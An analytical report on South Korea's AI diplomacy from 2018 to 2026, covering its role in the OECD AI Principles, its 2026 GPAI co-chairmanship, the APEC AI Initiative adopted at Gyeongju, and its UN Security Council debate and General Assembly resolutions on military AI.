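# South Korea's AI diplomacy in APEC, the OECD, GPAI and the United Nations, and with partner governments

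## Background, and Korea's role in the OECD and GPAI

South Korea ("Korea") is one of the world's main producers of the memory chips that AI systems need, while the companies with the strongest AI models are mostly American and Chinese. Since 2018, Korean governments have tried to gain a say in how states govern AI and, more recently, in how they share it. They have worked through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which has been in partnership with the OECD since 2024. They have also worked through agreements with individual governments, the United Nations, and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States and China.

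### Who makes Korea's AI diplomacy, and what they want

President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, sets the direction of AI policy and chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates that policy across ministries. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) is responsible for AI and represents Korea in GPAI. Its minister, Bae Kyunghoon, ranks as a deputy prime minister. He also became the committee's full-time deputy chair in May 2026, according to the Korean technology outlet DigitalToday.

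Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set up an AI Diplomacy Division as a temporary unit on 25 February 2025, a few months before Lee's election. In *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Launches AI Diplomacy Division* (2025), the ministry gave the division the tasks of building partnerships with governments such as the United States, taking part in AI talks at the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and APEC, and working with the other ministries. The finance and trade ministries take part when economic forums discuss AI.

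Korea officially aims to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, has three pillars: an ecosystem for AI innovation, a nationwide shift to AI, and a contribution to a "global AI basic society". The committee's reasons for acting included China's declared intention, in July 2025, to lead on technical standards and multilateral cooperation, which suggests that Korea's planners see a say in the rules as part of the competition.

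Lee uses "AI basic society" to mean a society in which everyone benefits from AI. Some official English texts use "AI universal basic society" instead. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, he urged governments to share the benefits of AI with all countries, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026) reports that the finance minister promised that October that Korea would help build a global version that leaves no country behind.

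South Korea's aim of ranking third in AI can fit with its aim of sharing AI with everyone, since a country that wants to rank third also needs partners and customers. The Korea Times reported that Bae travelled to New Delhi in February 2026 to widen "AI diplomacy" with the global South and to pursue joint projects with large countries and AI companies that would draw on Korea's strength in semiconductors.

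Korea already had some standing as a host of AI summits and as a lawmaker. In May 2024, Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. In September 2024, Seoul hosted the second international summit on responsible AI in the military domain, where about sixty countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The law, which puts duties on providers of high-impact and generative AI, took effect in January 2026.

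### The OECD AI Principles and Wonki Min's two chairs

Korea's oldest claim to influence over AI rules dates from May 2018, when the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group on what principles for AI might contain. Wonki Min, then Korea's vice-minister of science and ICT, chaired both the committee and the group, according to the OECD list of participants.

According to the drafting history in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the expert group "scoped" the Principles and its parent committee drafted the Recommendation, although people often credit the group with the drafting. Min presided over both stages. The group, more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then wrote a draft, drawing on the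 group's final document and consulting other OECD bodies, and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May.

The OECD works by consensus, so a chair cannot outvote anyone, but can order the agenda, decide which disagreements get time, try out compromise wording and judge when a text is ready. Min's double role most plausibly affected the speed of the work, since the committee approved a draft within weeks of the experts' last meeting and the whole process took a year. His effect on the content is much harder to identify. Korea had three members in the expert group, including Min, as did the US government. The moderators of the subgroups on the definition of AI and on the life cycle of an AI system came from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and a French research institute. Those two subjects make up the core of the group's published paper, which,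 according to the OECD abstract, "informed" the draft.

Korean officials and media have made stronger claims. Jo's *Korea Joins as Founding Member of the World's First AI International Consortium* credited Min with leading the adoption of the Principles. Vice-Minister Cho cited the two chairmanships when he spoke of Korea's "important role" at a 2021 event that the Korean government paid for (OECD, 2021). *Wonki Min*, a biography on the website of ITIF, an American technology think tank, also lists the chairmanships and what they produced. None of the three sources identifies a principle, clause or definition that came from Min or from Korea.

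The text itself has two halves. Five principles address everyone who builds or runs AI: their systems should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect the rule of law and human rights, be transparent and explainable, and be robust and safe, and someone should be accountable for them. Under the transparency principle, for instance, people whom an AI system harms should get enough information to challenge its output. The other half asks governments to:

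- invest in AI research and development;
- foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI;
- shape a policy environment that works together with those of other countries;
- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market;
- cooperate internationally.

These provisions are recommendations, and a government that ignores them faces no penalty. The committee must report to the OECD Council on how countries apply the text, first after five years and regularly after that.

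The Principles are not legally binding, but G20 leaders welcomed a version drawn from them in June 2019, and 46 governments had adhered to them by July 2021. The OECD Council revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the wider text in May 2024, when it added provisions on disinformation and on the safe override or shutdown of systems that behave in undesired ways. Korea had a smaller role by this stage. Slovakia chaired the working party on AI governance in 2024, and Korea was one of fourteen members of its bureau, or steering committee. A Korean delegate, Sangwon Ko, has also served as a vice-chair of the working party, according to a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

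### GPAI: a founding member without a centre

GPAI began as a proposal by Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2018, for an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. France, which held the presidency next, took up the idea. The United States stayed out at first but joined in 2020, partly to shape the body and partly to form a coalition that would isolate China, according to Andrew Wyckoff's *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings, 2024). The first Trump administration also wanted a name that did not recall the climate panel, so "panel" was changed to "partnership".

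Korea was among GPAI's fifteen founding members at its launch in June 2020, but it did not design the body. Jo reported that eight countries had already said they would join when Korea applied that spring. France and Canada approved the application. The science ministry said Korea joined to lead international discussion of AI and raise its standing in the field.

Expert working groups did GPAI's substantive work, overseen by centres in Montreal and Paris. Japan later added a centre in Tokyo, but Korea has no such centre. Wyckoff faulted this structure because other members saw control resting with the two founders. He also found that funding was short and uncertain, which drove staff away. The worst problem, in his view, was that participants disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Experts thought they would be recommending policy, while the American and some large European governments insisted that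 GPAI should only supply practical tools for policies made elsewhere. The result, he wrote, was frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs". He did credit GPAI with almost doubling its membership, to 29, in four years. Wyckoff had earlier run the OECD directorate responsible for AI, which is a reason for some caution about his unfavourable comparison of GPAI's output with the OECD's.

The members' decisions in 2024 support part of his diagnosis. According to the concept note that GPAI (2024) members approved that June, talks on a new agreement to host the secretariat had failed in 2023, and members chose to merge with the OECD's AI work to cut costs and duplication. They announced the merger in New Delhi in July. The merged partnership brought together 44 countries and the European Union, all with equal rights. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of countries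 to 46, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. China is not a member.

Three bodies now share the work:

| Body | Who meets, and how often | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers, normally once a year | Gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | All members, at least twice a year | Approves the work programme, budget, publications and new members, by consensus |
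| Steering Group | Interested members, the three centres and outside stakeholders, about once a month | Prepares proposals; takes no decisions |

One country, or a pair, chairs all three for a year. The chair's power is limited because the OECD secretariat drafts the reports and any member can block a decision. Under the 2024 rules, the chair also has to pay for the Council meeting. A chair can still start new work, however. The merger came out of a small working group that the then chair had proposed at the end of 2023.

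### The 2026 co-chairmanship

Korea and Singapore hold the chair together in 2026. Bae and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, led the Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February, on the margins of India's AI Impact Summit. It ended in a summary of the discussion, published by GPAI (2026), whereas both Council meetings of 2024 had produced declarations. Ministers welcomed the two new members and named their priority projects:

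- wider tracking of national AI policies, with live data on computing capacity and investment;
- an easier and broader reporting system for companies that follow the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI;
- further analysis of new developments, including AI agents;
- more open-source tools for the OECD's catalogue of trustworthy AI, with a contribution to India's Trusted AI Commons;
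- an AI Policy Toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI;
- a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

No item on this list can be clearly traced to Korea. The Hiroshima process began under Japan's G7 presidency, and the Trusted AI Commons came out of India's summit. The toolkit appears to be the project that Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* credits to Costa Rica's leadership. Computing capacity has the closest link to Korea. According to the Korean science ministry's account in DigitalToday, Bae presented Korea's expansion of its computing infrastructure, and participants agreed that stable access to such infrastructure was important. It is not known whether Korea asked for the new data.

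The meetings around the Council may have been more valuable than the Council itself. Bae discussed possible cooperation on AI standards with India's technology minister. He also discussed with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, how to carry out the technology agreement that Korea and the United States had signed in October 2025. The co-chairmanship gave Bae a reason to be there, though he would probably have gone to New Delhi for the summit anyway.

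Two of the projects have since produced results. In June 2026, OECD ministers took note of a pilot of the AI Policy Toolkit. In September, the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a GPAI-labelled paper that draws on interviews with organisations about how they develop, use and govern AI agents. Both continue the Council's programme, but no public source links either to a Korean proposal. No text from a later Council or Plenary meeting appears to be public.

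GPAI has been accused of producing little of use, but its ministers gave a more favourable assessment in New Delhi. They called the merger a success and said that GPAI had built "important bridges" between research and policy. They were assessing their own organisation, however, and their summary cites no law or policy that changed because of its work. Wyckoff had also expected the merger to help, by giving GPAI steady funding and a direct route into OECD recommendations. The 2026 outputs fit his forecast that GPAI would produce work more steadily. Evidence that governments act on those outputs would be a stronger test, but there is none yet.

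### The 2026 OECD ministerial meeting

That year Korea was also a vice-chair, with New Zealand, of the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, which Finland chaired in Paris on 3 and 4 June. It was the thirtieth year of Korea's OECD membership. Before the meeting, Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that it would help form international norms and share Korea's experience of AI, demographic change and the energy transition.

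The theme of the OECD ministerial meeting was industrial policy, and one of the six sessions on the agenda covered digital technology (OECD, 2026). Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, used the opening session on industrial policy to promote M.AX, the government's programme to bring AI into manufacturing. He took leading roles in three sessions and held some 20 bilateral meetings (Bae Moon-suk, *South Korea leads OECD ministerial talks, pushes back on EU steel curbs*, 2026). Much of that effort went into steel, because the European Union was about to cut its duty-free quota for steel imports almost by half. The second vice-minister of finance, Heo Jang, chaired the session on regulation, which also covered rules for moving data across borders (Herald Business, *Talks cover regulatory simplification, data governance framework*).

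Little of this reached the meeting's results. The one new standard that ministers welcomed concerned quantum technologies. On AI, they only "noted" the toolkit pilot, guidance for companies on responsible AI, and a report matching AI capabilities to occupations (OECD, 2026). The OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026), which Finland issued on its sole responsibility, mentions neither M.AX nor the AI basic society. It does support "Data Free Flow with Trust", which overlaps with the subject of Heo's session, but Japan had been promoting the idea under that name since 2019.

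### Chairs and funders

Other members have had a clearer influence on these institutions, often by paying for something that lasts. Canada and France funded the centres that ran GPAI's substantive work for four years, and Japan's centre in Tokyo gives it a permanent seat in the Steering Group in addition to its seat as a country. Germany has led and supported the OECD's research programme on AI and work since 2020, according to the OECD timeline. By comparison, Korea funded the 2021 side event, for which Vice-Minister Cho chose the three discussion questions, and has held a series of temporary chair positions.

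The Principles remain the best case for Korea's influence, because a Korean ran the process from the first expert meeting to the committee's approval of the draft, although no line of the text can be traced to him. In GPAI and at the 2026 ministerial meeting, the public evidence shows Korea presiding over projects led by others and presenting its own policies. Its newer proposals look more like what the funders did. Under the APEC AI Initiative of 2025, Korea undertook to pay for a regional AI centre itself, and its planned Global AI Hub would bring UN agencies to Korea.

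## The APEC AI Initiative adopted at Gyeongju in 2025

As APEC chair in 2025, Korea won agreement from all 21 members on the APEC AI Initiative, a voluntary programme that runs from 2026 to 2030. Korea's influence is clearer in the initiative than in the OECD Principles, because it includes a version of Lee's AI basic society and a Korean-funded regional AI centre.

### From Incheon to Gyeongju

Korea's theme for its APEC year was "Building a Sustainable Tomorrow", and it sought separate agreements from leaders on AI and demographic change. In August 2025 it hosted APEC's first ministerial meeting on digital technology and AI, in Incheon. Bae chaired the meeting, and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attended. According to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Baek Kyunghoon*, the science ministry considered the resulting statement significant because the United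 States and China had both agreed on a direction for AI policy.

In that statement, ministers commended Korea's work on an AI initiative due by the end of the year (APEC, 2025). Korea noted in a separate chair's statement that some delegations also raised Ukraine and Gaza (APEC, 2025).

Bargaining was harder at the leaders' meeting in Gyeongju on 31 October and 1 November. Negotiators finished the main declaration only six hours before Lee announced it, according to Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025). Lee said trade and investment were the main points of dispute. President Trump was in Korea that week, when the US and South Korean governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, but he left before the summit and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his place. The Trump administration opposed any reference to the World Trade Organization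 (WTO). Asia Business Daily reported that leaders left the WTO out of their declaration, while foreign and trade ministers kept it in theirs.

Those accounts concern the declaration, while the only reported dispute over the AI text was about the Asia-Pacific AI Center. An unnamed APEC official told Asia Business Daily (2026) that "some countries opposed it" and credited the eventual agreement to all-night efforts by Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of Korea's National Security Office. The official did not name the countries or give reasons. The article celebrates Korean officials' success and relies largely on their own words, so its account may be exaggerated.

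The final wording looks like the result of objections. Leaders "acknowledge Korea's decision" to establish the Center, but they neither create it themselves nor welcome it. They say it will be "self-funded and independently operated by Korea", and they also acknowledge "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies". Other members therefore owe it no money, APEC has no responsibility for it, and Korea has no exclusive claim to the role.

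### What members agreed to do

The text of the Initiative, published by APEC (2025), has three objectives. Members want AI innovation to support economic growth, with "secure, accessible and reliable" AI for all. They want every member to be able to take part, through cooperation and training. They also want to encourage the development and use of AI through investment in infrastructure and efficient use of energy. Three goals turn these objectives into suggested actions:

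| Goal | Main actions for members |
|---|---|
| AI transformation | Review their own readiness for AI; exchange policies and good practice; explore partnerships between governments and companies across borders, especially for small firms; keep improving the security and reliability of AI |
| Capacity at all levels | Train civil servants and use AI in public services; help small firms and start-ups adopt it; share retraining programmes that work; teach the public basic digital skills and responsible use |
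| Investment in infrastructure | Upgrade digital networks without wasting energy; encourage private investment in data centres and power supply; bring governments and investors together |

Most of these actions begin with a verb such as "encourage", "promote", "support" or "explore". Leaders set no targets for spending or for the number of people to train, and they set dates only for the reviews. They also acknowledged "member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies", which leaves each government free to regulate AI as it likes.

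The initiative includes the idea of an AI basic society without using the term. Under its second goal, leaders aim for "a society where everyone benefits from technological advancements", which is close to Lee's definition. According to Asia Business Daily, the presidential office counted this idea and the Center as Korean policies included in the text.

### Following the Initiative, or ignoring it

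If Peru, an APEC member, followed the Initiative, its government would first assess how far Peruvian companies and public agencies use AI and what they lack. The Initiative provides no questionnaire or deadline for this assessment, and Peru would not have to publish the result.

If the review found that few civil servants could use AI and that rural networks were poor, Peru could train officials under the second goal and ask other members which courses had worked. It might also send staff to Korea's Center once it opens. Under the third goal, Peru could improve its networks and start talks with data-centre investors. The Initiative provides no funding, but Peru could look for support elsewhere in APEC. Lee has said that a digital innovation fund launched at Korea's suggestion has helped members through about 100 projects.

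Peru would then describe its work at the annual joint meeting of two APEC bodies, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group. That meeting reviews progress on the Initiative. After consulting the working group, the steering group adds the results to its existing annual report to senior officials on APEC's wider plan for the digital economy. The final review is in 2030.

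If Peru did nothing, the only consequence would be having little to tell the joint meeting. Some officials may dislike having nothing to present to their peers every year, but members face no other pressure to act. The reviews have no targets to measure a member against, and the text provides for no outside assessor. Because the reviews depend on what governments choose to share, they can show what active members did but not how far the whole region has come.

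Korea also will not chair APEC while the reviews take place. China hosted in 2026, and APEC (2025) lists Viet Nam for 2027, Mexico for 2028 and Singapore for 2030, but no host for 2029.

### Why "safety" is missing

The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the Initiative, and "frontiers" appears only in a phrase about innovation. The text does not address the dangers of the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or loss of human control. It does use the word "secure", but security usually means protecting a system from attackers, while safety also covers harm that the system itself may do.

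Korea had signed a broader statement, the Seoul Declaration, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Ten governments, including Korea and the United States, and the European Union adopted the declaration, which aimed to promote AI safety, innovation and inclusion. China did not sign it. The APEC text emphasizes innovation and inclusion throughout but leaves out safety.

It dropped out late. In Incheon, ministers had called "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" the key to the benefits of digitalisation. In Gyeongju, leaders promised to enhance "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability", the same list in the same order without its first word. Other phrases from Incheon survived almost unchanged, including those on workforce policy and on upgrading networks, so the drafters probably worked from the ministers' text and removed the word deliberately. APEC's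 later texts bring some of this language back:

| Text | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers, Incheon, August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders' AI Initiative, November 2025 | No | No |
| Ministers, Chengdu, July 2026 | Yes, once | Yes |
| AI forum, Chengdu, July 2026 | No | Yes |

No public account identifies who wanted the word removed. The United States is the most likely candidate, since the Trump administration had taken "safety" out of the name of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. But its officials had accepted the word in Incheon.

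Korea could argue in defence of the thin text that the United States and China would not both have agreed to a stronger one. APEC decides by consensus, so either could have blocked the Initiative. Their positions were far apart and have remained so. At the Shenzhen summit a year later, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Growth, skills and investment were among the few subjects on which both could agree. The leaders' statement on the WTO supports this defence, because there too they left out wording that ministers had accepted.

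Critics can reply that the United States and China had already agreed to more. Both belong to the G20, whose leaders welcomed AI principles in 2019 that included safety. Korean reports called the Initiative the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both countries, but that is true only of separate texts devoted to AI. Critics can also argue that a non-binding sentence on testing or dangerous uses would not have created a global regulator.

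The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a network of business people, academics and officials that advises APEC, had already presented several specific proposals in Incheon. PECC (2025) asked for joint research on AI safety and for standardised tests for false or harmful output, bias and vulnerability to attack. It also wanted developers to tell the companies that build on their models more about what those models can and cannot do. The Initiative included none of these proposals, although leaders named the council as a partner in carrying it out.

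The need for consensus is a good explanation for why the Initiative contains no obligations, but a weaker one for why it never mentions risk. Ministers from the same 21 members accepted language on risk both before and after Gyeongju. Perhaps Washington scrutinises leaders' texts more closely than ministerial ones, as the WTO dispute suggests. The omission does little damage to a programme for training and investment, but it matters more if Korea wants to present the Initiative as a contribution to how states govern AI.

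### China's year in the chair

China, which succeeded South Korea as APEC host in 2026, continued to refer to the Initiative but did more to promote its own projects. Scoop's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme And Priorities In Shenzhen* reports that a Chinese official called for closer cooperation on frontier technologies and for compatible standards across borders.

Digital and AI ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. In their statement, published by APEC (2026), they named the Initiative once, as one of the plans guiding their work, and gave no results from any review. On technical standards, they agreed only to encourage members to share good practice voluntarily. They went further than the Initiative on harm, acknowledging online scams, data breaches and "the deliberate misuse of AI". They also encouraged support for open-source models with strong security. They repeated the caveat about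 members' "different approaches" almost word for word. In *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI*, CADE expects ministers to take up the Initiative's implementation again in Viet Nam in 2027.

China also held a forum on AI in Chengdu the next day. In May it had planned for the forum to produce an "Action Initiative on AI Development", according to APEC's *Cooperation in Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Members instead issued a statement promising to carry the Gyeongju Initiative further and to hold policy discussions on AI at the plenary of the Digital Economy Steering Group (APEC, 2026). This gives officials a regular occasion to talk about AI but adds no new duties. China, too, seems to have found that members would accept less than the host wanted.

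China tried again before the Shenzhen summit, proposing a statement that would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy while calling for safe and trusted development, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said on 17 November that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, but he gave no details in the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The day before, the United States had tightened rules meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad.

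Leaders met on 18 and 19 November. Besides their declaration, they adopted a general text (Xinhua, *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*, 2026) and a statement on digital technologies and employment (Xinhua, *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity*, 2026). It is unclear whether they adopted China's AI proposal as a separate document. In *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, the political scientist Zhu (2026) found "more pomp and circumstance than substance" in the summit, where a meeting between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin drew most of the attention.

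In his opening remarks, Lee reminded leaders of what they had endorsed in Gyeongju. He offered to share Korea's experience of developing advanced models with private companies, expanding computing infrastructure and using AI in manufacturing, according to ChinaTechNews' *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026). He again described the goal as an AI basic society. The Korean government's account, Lee Dasom's *President pitches AI, energy security, inclusive growth to APEC* (2026), adds that he presented such a society as the standard of a new era. He does not appear to have proposed any change to the Initiative or its reviews.

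### The Asia-Pacific AI Center a year later

Lee also told the leaders that the Asia-Pacific AI Center was "now being established" and would become a hub for regional cooperation. The Korean wording may be weaker. The headline of Choi Ki-chang's report, *李대통령 “추진 중인 아태 AI센터…”* (2026), describes the Center as 추진 중인, which can mean merely that the government is pursuing the project. Reports of the speech give no site, budget, staff numbers or opening date, and neither of the Chengdu statements mentions the Center.

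A year is a short time to set up a new institution, and Korea gave no deadline in the Initiative. Because Korea alone funds and runs the Center, other members cannot delay it, but they also have little stake in its success, and the annual reviews put no particular pressure on Korea to finish it.

China has used the room leaders left for "similar initiatives". On 4 September 2026, APEC ministers responsible for small businesses met in Guangzhou, where China set up an Asia-Pacific centre to help small firms with AI, according to CRI's *아시아·태평양 AI 중소기업 발전 지원 협력센터, 중국 광저우에 설립* (2026). The same day, the state newspaper China Daily ran an article, republished as People's Daily Online's *APEC role in AI cooperation draws praise* (2026), in which experts praised China for providing "public goods" for AI in the region. The Chinese centre has a narrower purpose than Korea's, but both could offer training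 to the same small companies.

The Korean government may also have shifted its attention from the Center to a larger project, the Global AI Hub, which would bring the AI work of many international organisations to Korea. Asia Business Daily reports that the Gyeongju agreement led Lee's advisers to the idea. By May 2026, the government was choosing a host city for the Hub and discussing its costs for the next year's budget. It has not publicly reported taking either step for the Center.

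## Korea's debates, resolutions and hosting bid at the United Nations

Korea has a far larger audience at the United Nations than in APEC or the OECD, and some governments there openly oppose its aims. Korea has sponsored a yearly resolution on military AI since 2024. It has also led a Security Council debate, taken a role in preparing the UN's annual meeting on AI governance, and asked UN agencies to bring some of their AI work to Korea.

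### The Security Council debate of September 2025

Korea held an elected seat on the Security Council in 2024 and 2025. Members take turns presiding for a month, and Korea used its turn in September 2025 to hold a debate on AI. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the debate Korea's "signature event". Lee chaired it in person on 24 September. The Council had held two briefings on AI since 2023, but this was its first open debate on the subject, so any UN member could ask to speak.

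Korea's ambassador to the UN, Cha Ji-hoon, attached a concept note to his *Letter dated 19 September 2025*. It put four questions to governments:

- How can they use AI to advance peace and security?
- How can the Council help ensure that AI is used responsibly and lawfully, for instance in peace operations and early warning?
- Which misuses of AI are most urgent, and what can the Council do about them with the tools it has?
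- How can it strengthen the work on AI that other bodies already do?

None of them asked whether states should accept binding limits.

Lee's statement appears in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, a machine-made transcript. He argued that nobody could reverse technological progress, so the only wise choice was to "compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind". Without preparation, he said, the technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain. He added that if AI brought about humanity's downfall, it would probably be because countries had failed to establish common global norms. He asked the Council to seek "new collective responses" to AI but did not propose any. He spent much of the rest of the statement listing what Korea had already done, ending with the AI basic society.

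Several poorer countries also voiced the worry behind the "silicon curtain" that day. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Korea had invited Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who grew up in Korea, to brief the Council. She made a technical case for wider access, calling for smaller models that learn from less data and for shared public computing resources.

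Korea's other invited expert, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He said scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. Systems beyond human level could then operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He urged governments to plan for this even if the probability was small, by funding research on safe AI and on ways to verify that countries keep their agreements, and by setting international "red lines".

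Lee treated the lack of common norms as the main danger, but if Bengio's warning is right, governments could agree on norms and still not know how to build systems that obey them. The APEC AI Initiative, which Lee promoted in the same speech, did not address this problem either.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thanked Korea for the debate but said the United States "totally" rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He described "so-called existential risk" as one of several ideological fixations that hindered progress. Instead of global governance, he offered "dealmaking and diplomacy", through which allies would build their own AI systems with American technology. Korea signed an agreement of roughly that kind, the Technology Prosperity Deal, the following month.

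China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, by contrast, wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI and called the Security Council's part in this "indispensable". He also attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", a complaint that fits American controls on chip exports. Russia doubted that AI in general belonged on the Council's agenda.

Because three of the five veto-holding members disagreed this much, the Council was never likely to make a substantial decision, and it does not appear to have made one at the debate. In its concept note, Korea had asked only for an exchange of views. The Stimson Center and Michael Klare mention no resolution or agreed statement in their published accounts of the meeting.

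The Stimson Center, an American think tank, found that speakers had raised so many different threats that the Council would need to narrow its focus if it wanted to continue. It thought a Slovenian proposal for regular briefings on AI was a practical next step. In *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Klare (2025) put Lee among the speakers who called for formal measures to control military AI, but Lee asked for common norms and responsible use, and the transcript of his speech contains no specific measure.

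*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter on 2025 by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, found that international efforts on the subject had grown broader and deeper. Korea's debate was part of that growth, and it brought presidents and ministers into a discussion that diplomats usually conduct. But Korea left the Council at the end of 2025 and could not call another debate itself.

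### The resolution on military AI

Korea has had more lasting results in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. With the Netherlands, it has proposed a resolution on "artificial intelligence in the military domain" every year since 2024. Such resolutions are recommendations to states, but they can also assign work to UN staff. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on a draft before the full Assembly does.

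| Year | Main request | First Committee vote | Full Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | States should address the opportunities and risks of military AI | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining. Against: North Korea, Russia | Adopted on 24 December |
| 2025 | States should meet for three days in Geneva in 2026 to exchange views | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining. Against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 167 for, 5 against |
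| 2026 | States should hold a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use | 171 for; no figures found for votes against or abstentions | No vote reported by early December |

The first version, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), was general. It affirmed that international law, including the law of war, applies to AI throughout its life cycle, and encouraged states to consider the subject from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical angles. The risks it listed included an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to armed groups, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

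After the first resolution, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in a 2025 report that states start a dedicated process on military AI. Korea and the Netherlands took up part of that advice in their second resolution, which called for informal exchanges in Geneva and a "written factual summary" for the First Committee, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices.

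The sponsors consulted other governments to win their majority. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council that his country had hosted a regional consultation in June 2025 with Korea, the Netherlands and Spain. The Dutch delegate who presented the second draft that November described talks with individual governments, open consultations and a core group of countries from several regions, according to a United Nations transcript.

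The United States still opposed the second resolution, though it had voted for the first and had signed the Technology Prosperity Deal with Korea the month before. The American delegation said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. This was Kratsios's argument applied to a much milder proposal, since the resolution created only a three-day meeting. The United States seems to object more to the UN process than to responsible use, since it had launched its own political declaration on responsible military AI, which Korea endorsed.

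The Korean and Dutch text is mild compared with another resolution that the Assembly adopted at the same meeting in December 2025, which demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The nuclear resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Britain, France, Russia and the United States all voted against it, according to the United Nations. Korea's resolution does not ask any army to give up a weapon or change how it operates, which must account for some of its much larger majority. The Korean government describes its resolution as the UN's only one on military AI, but that is hard to accept given the nuclear text.

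That description comes from *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the government's website about the vote of 30 October 2026. The article says the United Nations "has adopted" the third version, but the 171 votes were cast in the First Committee. The full Assembly may have voted since. On 4 December, the Chinese broadcaster CRI reported that the Assembly had passed another of the committee's drafts, a Chinese text on the peaceful uses of technology. No report of a vote on the military AI text has appeared, although the Assembly would be very unlikely to reject a draft with this much support.

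It is also unclear whether the United States opposed the draft again. Its position matters more than the five extra votes in favour, because a dialogue on military AI can achieve little if a leading military power refuses to take part. "Structured dialogue" suggests something more regular than the exchange in June, but it is still discussion rather than negotiation. In two years the sponsors have moved from a general appeal to a report, a meeting and now a plan for further meetings. This is quick for UN disarmament, but it has not yet produced any rules.

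### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a separate forum for civilian AI, the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with a 40-member scientific panel. Governments opened the Dialogue in New York on 25 September, the day after Lee's debate. According to the United Nations, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Korea's statement at that session does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Korea made any proposal of its own.

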